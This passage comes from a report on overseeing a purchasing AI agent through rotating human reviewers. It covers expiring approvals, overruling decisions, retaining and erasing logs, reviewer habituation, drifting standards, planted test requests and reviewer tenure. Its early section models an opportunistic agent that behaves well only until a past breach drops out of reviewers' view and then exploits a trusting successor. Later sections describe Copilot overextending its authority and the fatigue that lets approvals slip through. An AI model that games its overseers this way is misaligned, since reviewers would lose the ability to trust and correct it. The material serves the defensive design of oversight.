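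### A short record and the reputation bubble

One way to stop a register growing is to show reviewers only its recent entries. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) analyses how this affects trust. Its game-theoretic model has the same kinds of player as Pei's first model of erasable records, but nobody can erase anything, and each newcomer sees only what the long-lived player did in the last few periods. All the players are fully rational.

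Suppose the purchasing agent is opportunistic and its reviewers see six months of records. In month 5 it pays an invoice that a reviewer had told it to hold. The third reviewer, who serves from month 7 to month 9, can see the breach and knows the agent is opportunistic. But this reviewer also knows that the breach will drop out of view in month 11, and that the agent can then exploit a reviewer who thinks it is honest. The agent therefore has a reason to behave well until then.

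The third reviewer can therefore trust the agent a little, and the next reviewer can trust it more as month 11 approaches. Trust has to rise gradually, because the agent would have no reason to wait if reviewers trusted it fully at once or if their trust never rose. Liu and Skrzypacz call the result a reputation bubble. Reviewers who know about the breach benefit from the agent's temporary good behaviour, and the harm falls on a successor who sees a clean record.

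The bubble depends on that successor thinking the agent might be honest. An earlier version of the work, *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), found that with limited records, behaviour differs strikingly depending on whether everyone is certain of the player's type. The model also applies only if the agent plans around what its reviewers can see, which is as doubtful here as in Pei's work. But a reviewer on a three-month posting resembles the short-lived players. If such a reviewer grants a generous standing approval, the work gets easier immediately, and any loss may come after they have left.

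### Long memories for failures, short ones for successes

A different model supports forgetting some things. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, study a market in which each seller's quality can change. Buyers leave honest feedback after a purchase and never meet the same seller twice. From time to time a seller's quality is reset, and the new quality is good with probability μ. If resets happen at an average rate of φ per year, the probability that a seller is good t years after a negative record is

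μ(1 − e^(−φt))

and after a positive record it is

μ + (1 − μ)e^(−φt)

The table uses invented values of μ = 0.4 and two resets a year.

| Time since the record | Probability of being good after a positive record | After a negative record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 3 months | 76% | 16% |
| 6 months | 62% | 25% |
| 12 months | 48% | 35% |
| 18 months | 43% | 38% |

Suppose a good product is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. Buyers will pay at least 1 only if the seller has at least a 50% chance of being good. A seller with a negative record never has more than a 40% chance of being good, so if records are permanent, that seller never trades again. Every good seller eventually turns bad and gets a negative record, so all trade stops.

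Deleting records can prevent this, but positive and negative records need different treatment. Suppose 40 of 100 sellers are good. If negative records mark 30 of the bad ones, the other 70 have a 57% chance of being good, and buyers will try them. If positive records also single out 20 of the good sellers, only 20 of the remaining 50 are good. That is 40%, so nobody buys from them and none can earn a record. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that when average quality is low, the market should keep negative records for a long time and positive ones only briefly. In another version of the abstract, they specify that negative records should be kept for a long but limited time.

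In the basic model, sellers care only about the present sale, though Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo report similar results with patient sellers and with sellers who can improve through effort. They also acknowledge that Elul and Gottardi's model of credit markets leads to the opposite advice, which is to forget defaults and remember repayments forever. That line of work focuses on how records affect a borrower's effort, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo focus on what buyers learn by trying a seller.

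The assumption of changing quality is realistic for an AI agent, because a new model can make the agent better or worse overnight. It also explains why the refusal to merge records is hard to escape. A reviewer who lets the agent try again takes the blame if it fails, while later reviewers get most of the benefit of knowing that it works. In the market, the solution is to hide old failures so that buyers will experiment. A company employs all the reviewers, so it can order a trial instead of hiding anything.

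Both models are therefore compatible with keeping failures on the record for a long time. Liu and Skrzypacz's bubble forms because past misconduct stops being visible, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market depends on recent failures being recognisable. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model also suggests that approvals based on good performance should expire soon. Neither model is much help with the telephone rule, which would be needed however reliable the agent was.

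### End dates and review dates

A company can end a ruling's effect without removing it from the register. An expired approval no longer authorises anything, but the next reviewer can still read it and see how it worked out. These periods would suit the purchasing agent, though nobody has tested them:

| Entry | Period | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one action | One use | It authorises nothing more. |
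| Standing approval from one reviewer | Three months | The agent must ask again. |
| Standing approval from the panel | Six months | The agent must ask again. |
| Refusal because the agent was unreliable | Six months | A reviewer considers a supervised trial. The refusal stands until then. |
| Rule that requires a check | Twelve months | The person with authority over the rule reviews it. The rule stands until then. |

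A missed deadline should never give the agent more freedom. If the telephone rule lapsed automatically after a year and the finance department was too busy to renew it, the agent could pay new accounts without a call.

Three months is the length of one posting, so each reviewer has to decide whether to renew the approvals they inherit. At two new approvals a month, the agent would have about six in force if reviewers renewed none. If they renewed every one, it would still have 36 after 18 months, and reviewers would be handling about 12 renewals a month, probably by clicking without reading. To avoid this, software can let unused approvals lapse and show, for the rest, how often the agent relied on them and what went wrong. (A later section covers how broad standing approvals build up in Claude Code.)

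Some changes can't wait for the end date. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents can do, give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Everyone who approved the tool approved something else. The register lists the policy and model versions behind each ruling, and if it also lists the tools, software can find the affected entries:

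- When the agent gets a new model, suspend the standing approvals that rested on the old model's accuracy, and reconsider refusals that rested on its mistakes.
- When a tool is new or behaves differently, review every approval that lets the agent use it.
- When a policy changes, review every entry that cites the old version.
- When the reason for a ruling no longer holds, review that ruling, whatever its date.

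Standing approval 207, for example, lets the agent pay matched invoices under $500 into known accounts. Before renewing it for a new model, the company can have the model process old invoices whose correct treatment the company already knows, without making payments. If the model handles n randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such invoices is below 3/n. Sixty invoices without a mistake give a limit of 5%, and 300 give 1%. The test takes little of a reviewer's time, since software can compare the model's answers with the known ones.

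### Overruling an earlier decision

Even without a request from the agent, a reviewer may conclude that an old ruling is wrong. How freely they can act should depend on whether the change restricts the agent or gives it more freedom. Any reviewer can suspend a standing approval immediately, because the worst result is usually a delay. A suspension needs a deadline, perhaps a week, by which someone with authority confirms or lifts it, or suspensions will pile up as old refusals do. Relaxing a standing rule should need the same authority as making it, and the person proposing the change should have to address the reason given in the original entry.

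Suppose that in month 23 the bank check passes an account in the name of Brandt Supply, which a stranger has opened to imitate Brandt Supplies. The panel ends the trial that it began in month 20, which is entry 351. The new entry might read:

| Field | Entry 377 |
|---|---|
| Decision | The bank check no longer replaces a telephone call. Finance rings before any payment into a new account, whatever the amount. |
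| Reason | The check accepted an account in a name one word different from the supplier's. |
| Earlier rulings | Overrules 351. Entry 42 applies in full again. |
| Authority | The panel that made 351. |
| Takes effect | Today, 2:00 p.m. |
| Payments affected | Two waiting, now on hold. One sent at 11:20 a.m., which the bank is trying to recall. |
| Notified | Payment software, 2:00 p.m. Agent, 2:01 p.m. Eighth reviewer and stand-in, 2:10 p.m. |

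In an append-only register, nobody can mark entry 351 as overruled. Software has to work out each entry's status from later entries and display it alongside the entry, so that anyone who opens 351 first sees 377, which overruled it. The search index and the agent's working guide also need to be updated with this status.

The row for affected payments is there because withdrawing permission doesn't undo what the agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credentials blocks new requests but doesn't cancel one that another service has already received. If that service hasn't replied, the company may not know whether the payment went through, and has to ask the bank before trying again. Zhou and Zhang also suggest recording which version of a permission authorised each action. If every payment under the trial cites entry 351, the panel can list them all and have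 someone telephone those suppliers too.

### When only one side knows

Overruling fails if the change reaches the reviewers but not the agent, or the agent but not the reviewers. What goes wrong depends on whether the new ruling is looser or stricter:

| Who knows | Looser ruling (351 allows the bank check) | Stricter ruling (377 ends it) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewers | The agent keeps asking for calls that nobody needs. | The agent keeps paying up to $1,000 on the strength of a bank check, and the reviewers believe it has stopped. |
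| Only the agent | A reviewer sees a payment without a call, treats it as a breach and may ban what the panel allowed. | The agent asks for a call. The reviewer thinks the bank check is enough and tells it to go ahead. |

The most dangerous case is a stricter ruling that only the reviewers know about. They have no reason to look for payments they think can't happen, and the trial's original end date is three months away.

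Something similar happened with Microsoft Copilot, in another incident that Wang and colleagues classed as overextended authority. The owners of more than 20,000 collections of code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, had made them private or deleted them. These changes did not affect copies saved while the code was public, and Copilot kept returning material from those copies, including passwords and access keys.

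For a stricter ruling, the company should therefore first change the payment software so that it blocks the payment whatever the agent remembers, and then notify the agent and the reviewers. For a looser ruling, the company should tell the reviewers first, because they should distrust an agent's own report that the rules have been relaxed. The agent's reply that it has understood isn't enough, since a later summary may omit the notice. The company can check whether the change has taken effect by making a harmless test request, such as a payment of one cent to a new account that it owns. It should test old tasks the same way, because a restarted task may bring back its old permissions, as in Claude Cowork.

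### Six months of logs and 18 months of service

The law sets a minimum time for which companies must keep some records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Businesses that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring of individuals, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

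An agent that matches invoices and pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the six-month minimum may never apply to it. But a company could easily adopt six months as its standard and delete everything older. At the end of month 18, it would have only the logs from months 13 to 18, which cover the fifth and sixth reviewers. It would have deleted the logs from the first four reviewers, which cover two-thirds of the agent's service.

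The second reviewer typed the telephone ruling in month 5, so the company would delete that message, the evidence for the rule, in month 11, six months before the rule's yearly review. A standing approval from the same day would still work, because the agent keeps it in a settings file. The company would recreate the problem of an approval that outlives its conditions, even though it kept its logs for as long as the Act would require of a high-risk system. It would also give its reviewers the six-month window that produces Liu and Skrzypacz's bubble.

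The six-month period is a minimum, and it applies to automatic logs, which needn't contain a reviewer's reasons. A better rule for the register is to keep each ruling and its evidence while the ruling has any effect, and afterwards for as long as someone might reasonably dispute what the agent did under it. Routine log entries that support no ruling can be deleted much sooner.

### Erasing personal data

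Data-protection law, by contrast, can require a company to delete data. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo describe the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring the deletion of personal data after a limited time. The regulation doesn't set a general number of months, but a company may keep data that identifies a person only for as long as it needs the data for its purpose. People can also ask for erasure in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data, and the company normally has one month to respond. It can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, as tax law often does for invoices, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

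Most of the purchasing agent's register is about companies, whose account numbers are not usually personal data. But it also contains the names of suppliers' staff and of the reviewers. If Brandt Supplies is a one-person business, the sixth reviewer's note about the oddly written dates records a suspicion about an identifiable person. Once the company has confirmed that the letter was genuine, it has little reason to keep that note.

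Personal data is hard to erase from an append-only register, because removing a name from an entry changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain. The simplest solution is to leave personal data out of the entries. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea for personal AI assistants in *What should AI forget?* They drew up 15 categories of information from 179 cases in which people wanted an assistant to forget something, then built a filter that keeps conversations in a user's chosen categories out of the assistant's memory. The 15 people who tried the filter found it more usable than deleting memories afterwards. The study was small and involved private users, but a company has the same reason to filter at the start, since it may later have trouble finding every copy of the data.

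When a ruling needs personal data as evidence, the company can keep the documents in a separate store and put only a hash of each one in the register. A plain hash doesn't protect short data such as a telephone number, because anyone could compute the hashes of all possible numbers and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to each document before computing the hash, and keep that value with the document. After the company deletes both, the entry and its hash remain unchanged and the chain can still be verified, but nobody can use the hash to recover the number.

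The company also has to delete the copies in the agent's memory, the working guide, the search index and old handover pages, and make sure restoring a backup doesn't bring them back. A new register entry should then record what the company deleted, when and on whose authority, without repeating the data. For the forged Calder Pumps email, the entry might include: "Attachment to 42 deleted. It contained a supplier employee's name and mobile number. The ruling still applies." A later reviewer can follow the telephone rule without that name, because the rule's written reason doesn't depend on who was imitated.

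## Detecting standards that loosen from reviewer to reviewer

Reviewers can apply the telephone rule less and less strictly while its wording in the register stays the same. Nobody overrules entry 42, so the register doesn't show the change.

A rise in approvals has three likely explanations, and the approval rate can't show which one is happening. A reviewer may have grown used to approving and begun to read less carefully, which psychologists call habituation. Each reviewer may be judging requests against the last approval instead of the original ruling, so that small concessions add up from one reviewer to the next. Or the agent may have improved and earned more trust, in which case the standard may not have changed, because better requests pass the same test more often.

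### Reviewers who get used to approving

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had written for public software projects. Each reviewed at least ten of the agents' proposed changes, and together they made 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share they sent back for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. But only 52% of reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

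Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The proposed changes did not get smaller over time, so their size does not explain the rise. General leniency does not explain it either, because approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

However, Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year that may have improved it. Better code would also explain why approvals rose for agents and not for people. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write, however carefully they read, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Timing doesn't settle the question either, because the median wait for a review, which rose from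 3.9 hours to 13.5, includes time in the queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

A company can avoid the problem of unknown quality by planting a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who coded in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, but about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

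Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who completed 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. No tester had their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system.

Anthropic also designed the comparison and benefits if customers conclude that manual review doesn't work. It published the test to promote auto mode, in which a classifier (an automatic check) replaces most manual approvals, and reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, manual review of long sessions would look safe only if the 5% figure were wrong by a wide margin.

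Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which could be right if nearly all the commands are routine. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do push back on larger decisions. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look, but this will also flag many careful reviewers. If 97% of requests deserve approval, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row.

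When a reviewer leaves, the agent's next supervisor inherits their standing approvals, which a careless or tired reviewer may have granted just to stop the interruptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run whatever code the agent writes.

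### Judging against the last approval

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, says that reviewers of agents soon go from doing a good job to a poor one. He relates this to "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. This can also happen across successive reviewers, even if each one pays attention.

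Imagine a ruling that the head of finance must countersign any payment above $10,000. An invoice arrives for $10,500, and the reviewer lets it through because 5% over seems close enough. The next reviewer finds that payment in the register and allows 5% more than that. If twelve successive reviewers each do the same, the limit becomes

$10,000 × 1.05¹² ≈ $17,959

Twelve three-month postings take three years. Each reviewer allowed only 5% more than the last and could cite a precedent for it. If all twelve had measured that 5% from the original ruling, they would have approved nothing above $10,500. Twelve successive steps of 2% would take the limit to $12,682, and steps of 10% would take it to $31,384.

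The limit can rise even when reviewers have no tendency to be lenient, because an approval raises the precedent and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Suppose the agent always asks for 5% more than the largest sum approved so far, and each reviewer is equally likely to approve or refuse. Twelve reviewers will approve about six increases, raising the limit from $10,000 to about $13,400.

For sums of money, the reviewer's screen should show the original limit beside the latest approved sum, and the register should label anything above the original limit as an exception that can't serve as a precedent. It is harder to see how far a rule like "ring a number we already held" has moved, because nobody can measure the change in percentages.

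### Groups whose members change one at a time

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell tested how long an artificial standard lasts when the people who introduced it leave. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People sat in small groups and said aloud how far they thought it had moved. Without outside influence, their estimates averaged about 4 inches. In some groups, the researchers planted collaborators who said 15 or 16 inches, then replaced the members one at a time with newcomers.

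The newcomers went along with the exaggeration at first, but estimates then fell back towards the normal level. Baum, Richerson and colleagues note in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* that some exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last collaborator had left. Jacobs and Campbell's explanation was that each newcomer's estimates were a little closer to normal than those of the members they learned from, much as each reviewer in the payment example went slightly further than the last.

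MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, thought the planted standard had collapsed quickly because it was so implausible. They repeated the experiment with high school students and two planted ranges, 9 to 15 inches and 15 to 21 inches. Groups with no collaborators settled at about 4 or 5 inches. The table shows what happened once all the collaborators had left, with one member replaced in each round:

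| Round | Median estimate, planted range 9–15 | Newcomer's estimates in that range | Median estimate, planted range 15–21 | Newcomer's estimates in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 inches | 93% | 16.5 inches | 55% |
| 4 | 9.5 inches | 70% | 7.7 inches | 5% |
| 8 | 7.5 inches | 25% | 6.0 inches | 0% |

The more extreme standard disappeared faster, and by the fourth round groups in that condition were giving lower estimates than groups in the moderate condition. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern was strong.

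In these experiments, standards moved towards what newcomers would have said if left alone. Reviewers' standards may do the same. If so, drift should slow as it approaches the reviewers' own opinion, and the $17,959 calculation would be too pessimistic in the long run. A company can estimate where the drift would stop by asking a few finance staff who have never read the register to rule on some old requests. If most of them would accept a confirming email, the telephone rule will tend to loosen over time.

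The participants also had no reason to believe in 15 inches apart from hearing other people say it. A reviewer who reads about the forged Calder Pumps email has a better reason to keep telephoning, so the written explanation for the rule may also slow the drift. On the other hand, the newcomers sat with three more experienced members, while the purchasing agent's reviewers usually meet one predecessor for half an hour.

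Written instructions may not be enough when a rule takes a lot of work to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) in which groups of three had to make their numbers add up to a target without communicating. Some groups started with an easy procedure and others with a difficult one, and the experimenters explained the group's procedure to every newcomer. The groups with difficult procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation, but the groups with easy procedures kept them for all eleven generations. So the company should make the telephone call as easy as possible, for example by having the payment software display the old number and dial it.

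Successive members of a group can also learn a good practice from its results. Baum and colleagues had groups of four choose between word puzzles that paid 10 cents each and puzzles that paid 25 cents but were followed by a wait. One member was replaced every 12 minutes. Puzzles took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait the 10-cent puzzles earned roughly 10 cents a minute and the 25-cent puzzles about 6. All six groups strongly preferred the 10-cent puzzles by the fourth generation. With a one-minute wait, the 25-cent puzzles were slightly better, but most groups went back and forth. The result of skipping a telephone call is much harder to learn from than the results with either wait, because skipping the call saves time every day and does no harm until a forger writes in.

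A well-known experiment appeared to show that people overlook misconduct when it grows gradually. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, paid 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar, which always held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The others saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52% of them and the second group approved 24%.

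This result is no longer usable as evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators explain where the data in their joint papers came from, Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of a representative study had failed and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard dismissed Gino that May after allegations of research misconduct, which she has denied. The experiment also had the same approver throughout, so it could not have shown what happens when one approver replaces another.

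### Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones

Section 510(k) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets manufacturers sell many kinds of medical device without a full review of safety and effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must instead agree that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Some of these chains go back to products sold before the law changed in 1976, most of which never had a federal safety review.

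Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013. The ASR XL, a metal hip implant made by DePuy, descended from 95 earlier devices. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after figures from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that clearance of this kind generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because nobody had assessed many of the predicates for safety and effectiveness. The committee added that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe. The FDA can ask for evidence about how a new device differs from its predicate. But a regulator can examine each difference carefully and still never compare the latest device with the standard that the first should have met.

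When the ninth reviewer of the purchasing agent cites the eighth's approval of a confirming email, the software can follow the register's links back to entry 42 and display that entry's wording and reason. After three links, the company could also require the reviewer to justify the approval from the original reason, without citing any approvals in between.

### When standards tighten

Reviewers can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge 240 research proposals as members of an ethics board. After the first 96, the researchers showed some participants fewer clearly unethical proposals. Those participants then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start, while participants who saw a steady mix did not change. In a similar task, people began to call purple dots blue when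 blue dots became rare, even when the researchers had told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

By the same process, reviewers of a well-behaved agent might start refusing borderline requests that their predecessors would have approved. But a larger body of research finds that people miss rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in luggage. Making targets rare could raise the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

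Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In tasks like Levari's, people who are told after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to report the rare thing, and people who get no feedback become more willing to, though the second effect is less dependable. Caruso and colleagues say that in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, where novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, rarity made both groups more reluctant if they had feedback but had no significant effect on either if they didn't. Experience doesn't protect people much, since *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake identity documents.

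If the purchasing agent's reviewers hold up an honest payment, the supplier complains within days, but if they approve a forged one, they may not hear about it for weeks. This uneven feedback makes their standards more likely to loosen than tighten, although nobody has tested this with reviewers of agents. A company should use a test that can detect both loosening and tightening.

### A test with 40 reference cases

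Reference cases are a fixed set of cases that reviewers judge at intervals to show whether their standard has moved. The test has four steps:

1. Choose 40 old requests by subject, such as payments to new accounts or payments just over a limit, without looking at how the reviewers ruled.
2. Prepare each one as for a blind repeat test, and include the agent's model and its record of mistakes at the time.
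3. Give the cases to each new reviewer in their second week, after they have read the rules in force.
4. Count how many refusals have become approvals and how many approvals have become refusals.

Choosing cases by their rulings would distort the result. Suppose any reviewer would approve a certain kind of borderline request 30% of the time. If the company picks 20 that reviewers approved and 20 that they refused, an equally strict successor will on average reverse 14 of the approvals and only 6 of the refusals, and so will look much stricter than their predecessors.

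The eleventh reviewer's results might look like this:

| Original ruling | Now approved | Now refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (18 cases) | 17 | 1 |
| Refused (22 cases) | 9 | 13 |

The 30 unchanged cases carry no information about direction, so the calculation uses only the ten that flipped. If the standard has not moved, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, ten have exactly nine going to approval and one has all ten. Nine or more flips to refusal would have been just as surprising, so the exact two-sided probability is

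2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 2.1%

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for this result. Other results are less clear:

| Flips to approval | Flips to refusal | Two-sided probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% |

Only a large shift can be detected from one reviewer's results. If the standard has moved enough that 70% of flips go to approval, a reviewer with ten flips has a 15% chance of producing a split as lopsided as nine to one. Pooling the flips of four such reviewers raises the chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level to about 70%, or somewhat less because they all judged the same cases. A company that tests twelve reviewers separately at the 5% level has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should respond to a single alarm by talking with the reviewer, not reprimanding them.

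The company should always compare reviewers with the original rulings. The original reviewers approved 18 of the 40 cases. If the next six people to take the test approve 18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 26, each approves at most two more than the person before, a change too small for any test to detect. But the last person approves eight more than the original reviewers. A company that compared each reviewer only with the one before would make the same mistake as the reviewers who allowed 5% above the last approved sum.

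People who know they are taking a test read more carefully, so this procedure won't reveal much habituation. To measure habituation, the company can add a few requests with an obviously wrong detail to the ordinary queue, some early in a posting and some late, with the payments disabled. Reviewers should know that this happens but not when. One reviewer will see too few planted requests to support a conclusion, so the company should combine the results from several postings.

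### Telling loosening from earned trust

Because each reference case states which model the agent was using and how reliable it was, the cases show whether the standard has moved even when the agent has improved. A reviewer who approves more only because the new model makes fewer mistakes should still refuse an old request from the old model. Yu and colleagues had no such fixed cases, which is why their data cannot separate habituation from trust in better code. The three explanations should leave different evidence:

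| Explanation | Reference and planted cases | Mistakes among live approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Reviewers miss more planted requests late in a posting | Rise during each posting |
| Judging against the last approval | More refusals become approvals with each successor | Rise from one reviewer to the next |
| Earned trust | No change | Stay level or fall |

To fill in the last column, someone has to check outcomes, because a payment to a forger looks like any other until the real supplier asks for its money. The company should draw a random sample of recent approvals that the original standard would have refused. Someone other than the agent and the approving reviewer should then find out what happened in each case, for example by calling the supplier on the old number.

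This can justify a looser standard when mistakes cost little and requests are frequent. For example, the company can check hundreds of matched invoices under $500 in a month.

Outcomes can't do the same for the telephone rule. If a call costs $10 in staff time and the average payment to a new account is $3,900, skipping the call makes sense only if fewer than one such payment in 390 goes to a forger. By the 3/n rule for samples without a mistake, it would take about 1,170 payments without a fraud to establish that the rate is that low. A company with 30 changes of bank details a year would need 39 years to make that many. Several reviewers in a row could skip the calls, see no harm and believe that experience had proved them right.

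The reason for a ruling also determines whether the agent's improved performance justifies relaxing it. Reviewers once refused to let the agent merge supplier records because its software made mistakes, so better software is a good reason to relax that ruling. The telephone rule protects against forged letters, and a more accurate agent doesn't make forgery less common. If outcomes do support a looser standard, the person with authority over the rule should record it as a new ruling with its own reason, so that later reviewers can be tested against a standard that somebody chose.

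### Keeping the cases secret and current

Reference cases stop working once reviewers recognise them. The auditor, who already holds the register's daily hash, can hold the cases and the results too. Both should stay out of the agent's memory, since an agent that helps reviewers could easily mention them. The original requests are still in the register, so the auditor should also change the names, dates and amounts to prevent a reviewer from looking up the answer. These changes must preserve the details that decided the case. In the Calder Pumps case, the new version must keep the one-letter difference in the sender's address, because the refusal depended on it.

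A larger pool also helps. With 100 cases, the auditor can give every reviewer the same 20 and draw each reviewer's other 20 at random, so a reviewer who hears about the test from a colleague will know only some of the cases in their own. If reviewers begin to agree with the original rulings much more often on the shared 20 than on the rest, the shared cases have probably leaked.

Cases also go out of date. When the company changes its payments policy, the auditor should withdraw only the cases whose correct answer has changed. New kinds of request need new cases. For about a year, reviewers should judge the old and new cases together, so that the company can tell a change in the reviewers from a change in the set's difficulty.

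The panel should decide the answer to each new case itself, working from the original rulings and their reasons, rather than copy the ruling from last year's log. If reviewers have been loosening their standards, the logged rulings already reflect the looser standard. A company that replaced ten of its 40 cases each year and copied the logged rulings would, after four years, be comparing its reviewers with their immediate predecessors, and the test would not detect the loosening. The panel should also keep at least ten of the oldest cases in the set as long as their answers remain valid.

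## Choosing how long each reviewer serves

The purchasing agent's reviewers serve three months each, so the person who saw the forged Calder Pumps email in month 5 had left long before Harrow Tools' letter arrived in month 16. A single reviewer serving the first 18 months would have seen both. But by month 16 that reviewer would have approved thousands of honest invoices and might have read the letter less carefully than a newcomer.

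A reviewer who serves for a long time can remember past rulings and learn what is normal. But many reviewers fall into the habit of approving more as they gain experience, and a long-serving reviewer can become too close to the agent. Someone who has defended the agent to colleagues for a year has a reason to excuse its mistakes, and the agent has had a year to store what that person lets through. Nobody appears to have compared long and short terms for reviewers of agents, and the evidence from inspectors, auditors and legislators conflicts.

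### Repeat visits to medical device plants

The best case for frequent changes of reviewer comes from the FDA, which inspects medical device plants about every two years. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 product recalls. When the investigator was new to a plant, the risk of a recall was 31% lower after a good result than after a poor one. When the investigator had been there before, the result no longer predicted recalls. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the result.

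Investigators didn't become noticeably more lenient. Ball and colleagues' appendix shows no clear change in how often they gave the most serious rating on repeat visits to a plant. A company that watched only its reviewers' approval rates could miss a decline like this. Siemsen suggested in Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017) that plant managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator. The purchasing agent's requests could likewise get sloppier in whatever details the current reviewer never checks.

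The FDA didn't assign investigators at random, and plants making the highest-risk devices received more repeat visits. Ball and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between investigators, but the FDA may have had other reasons for sending an investigator back that also made a recall more likely. Only 171 of the inspections were third visits. Investigators in this study also became familiar with a plant through visits every couple of years, so the percentages can't be converted into months of daily work with an agent.

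The appendix also separates repeat visits by whether the same investigator had made the plant's previous inspection, which was true of 73% of the 1,570 repeat visits. Each extra visit of this kind was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. Returning after someone else had inspected the plant was associated with a risk about 40% lower. If these differences are causal, the harm comes from unbroken service rather than experience, and a company could benefit from bringing former reviewers back after a gap.

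Ball and colleagues nevertheless preferred never sending an investigator back to the same site. They estimated that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall. That estimate also assumes the repeat visits caused the extra recalls.

### Audit partners

Studies of auditors give less support to rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, uses the audit regulator's data to study audits before and after these handovers. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory rotations between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no evidence that audit quality fell as partners served longer,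 and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audits took more hours and earned lower fees just after a rotation, but both changes reversed during the new partner's term.

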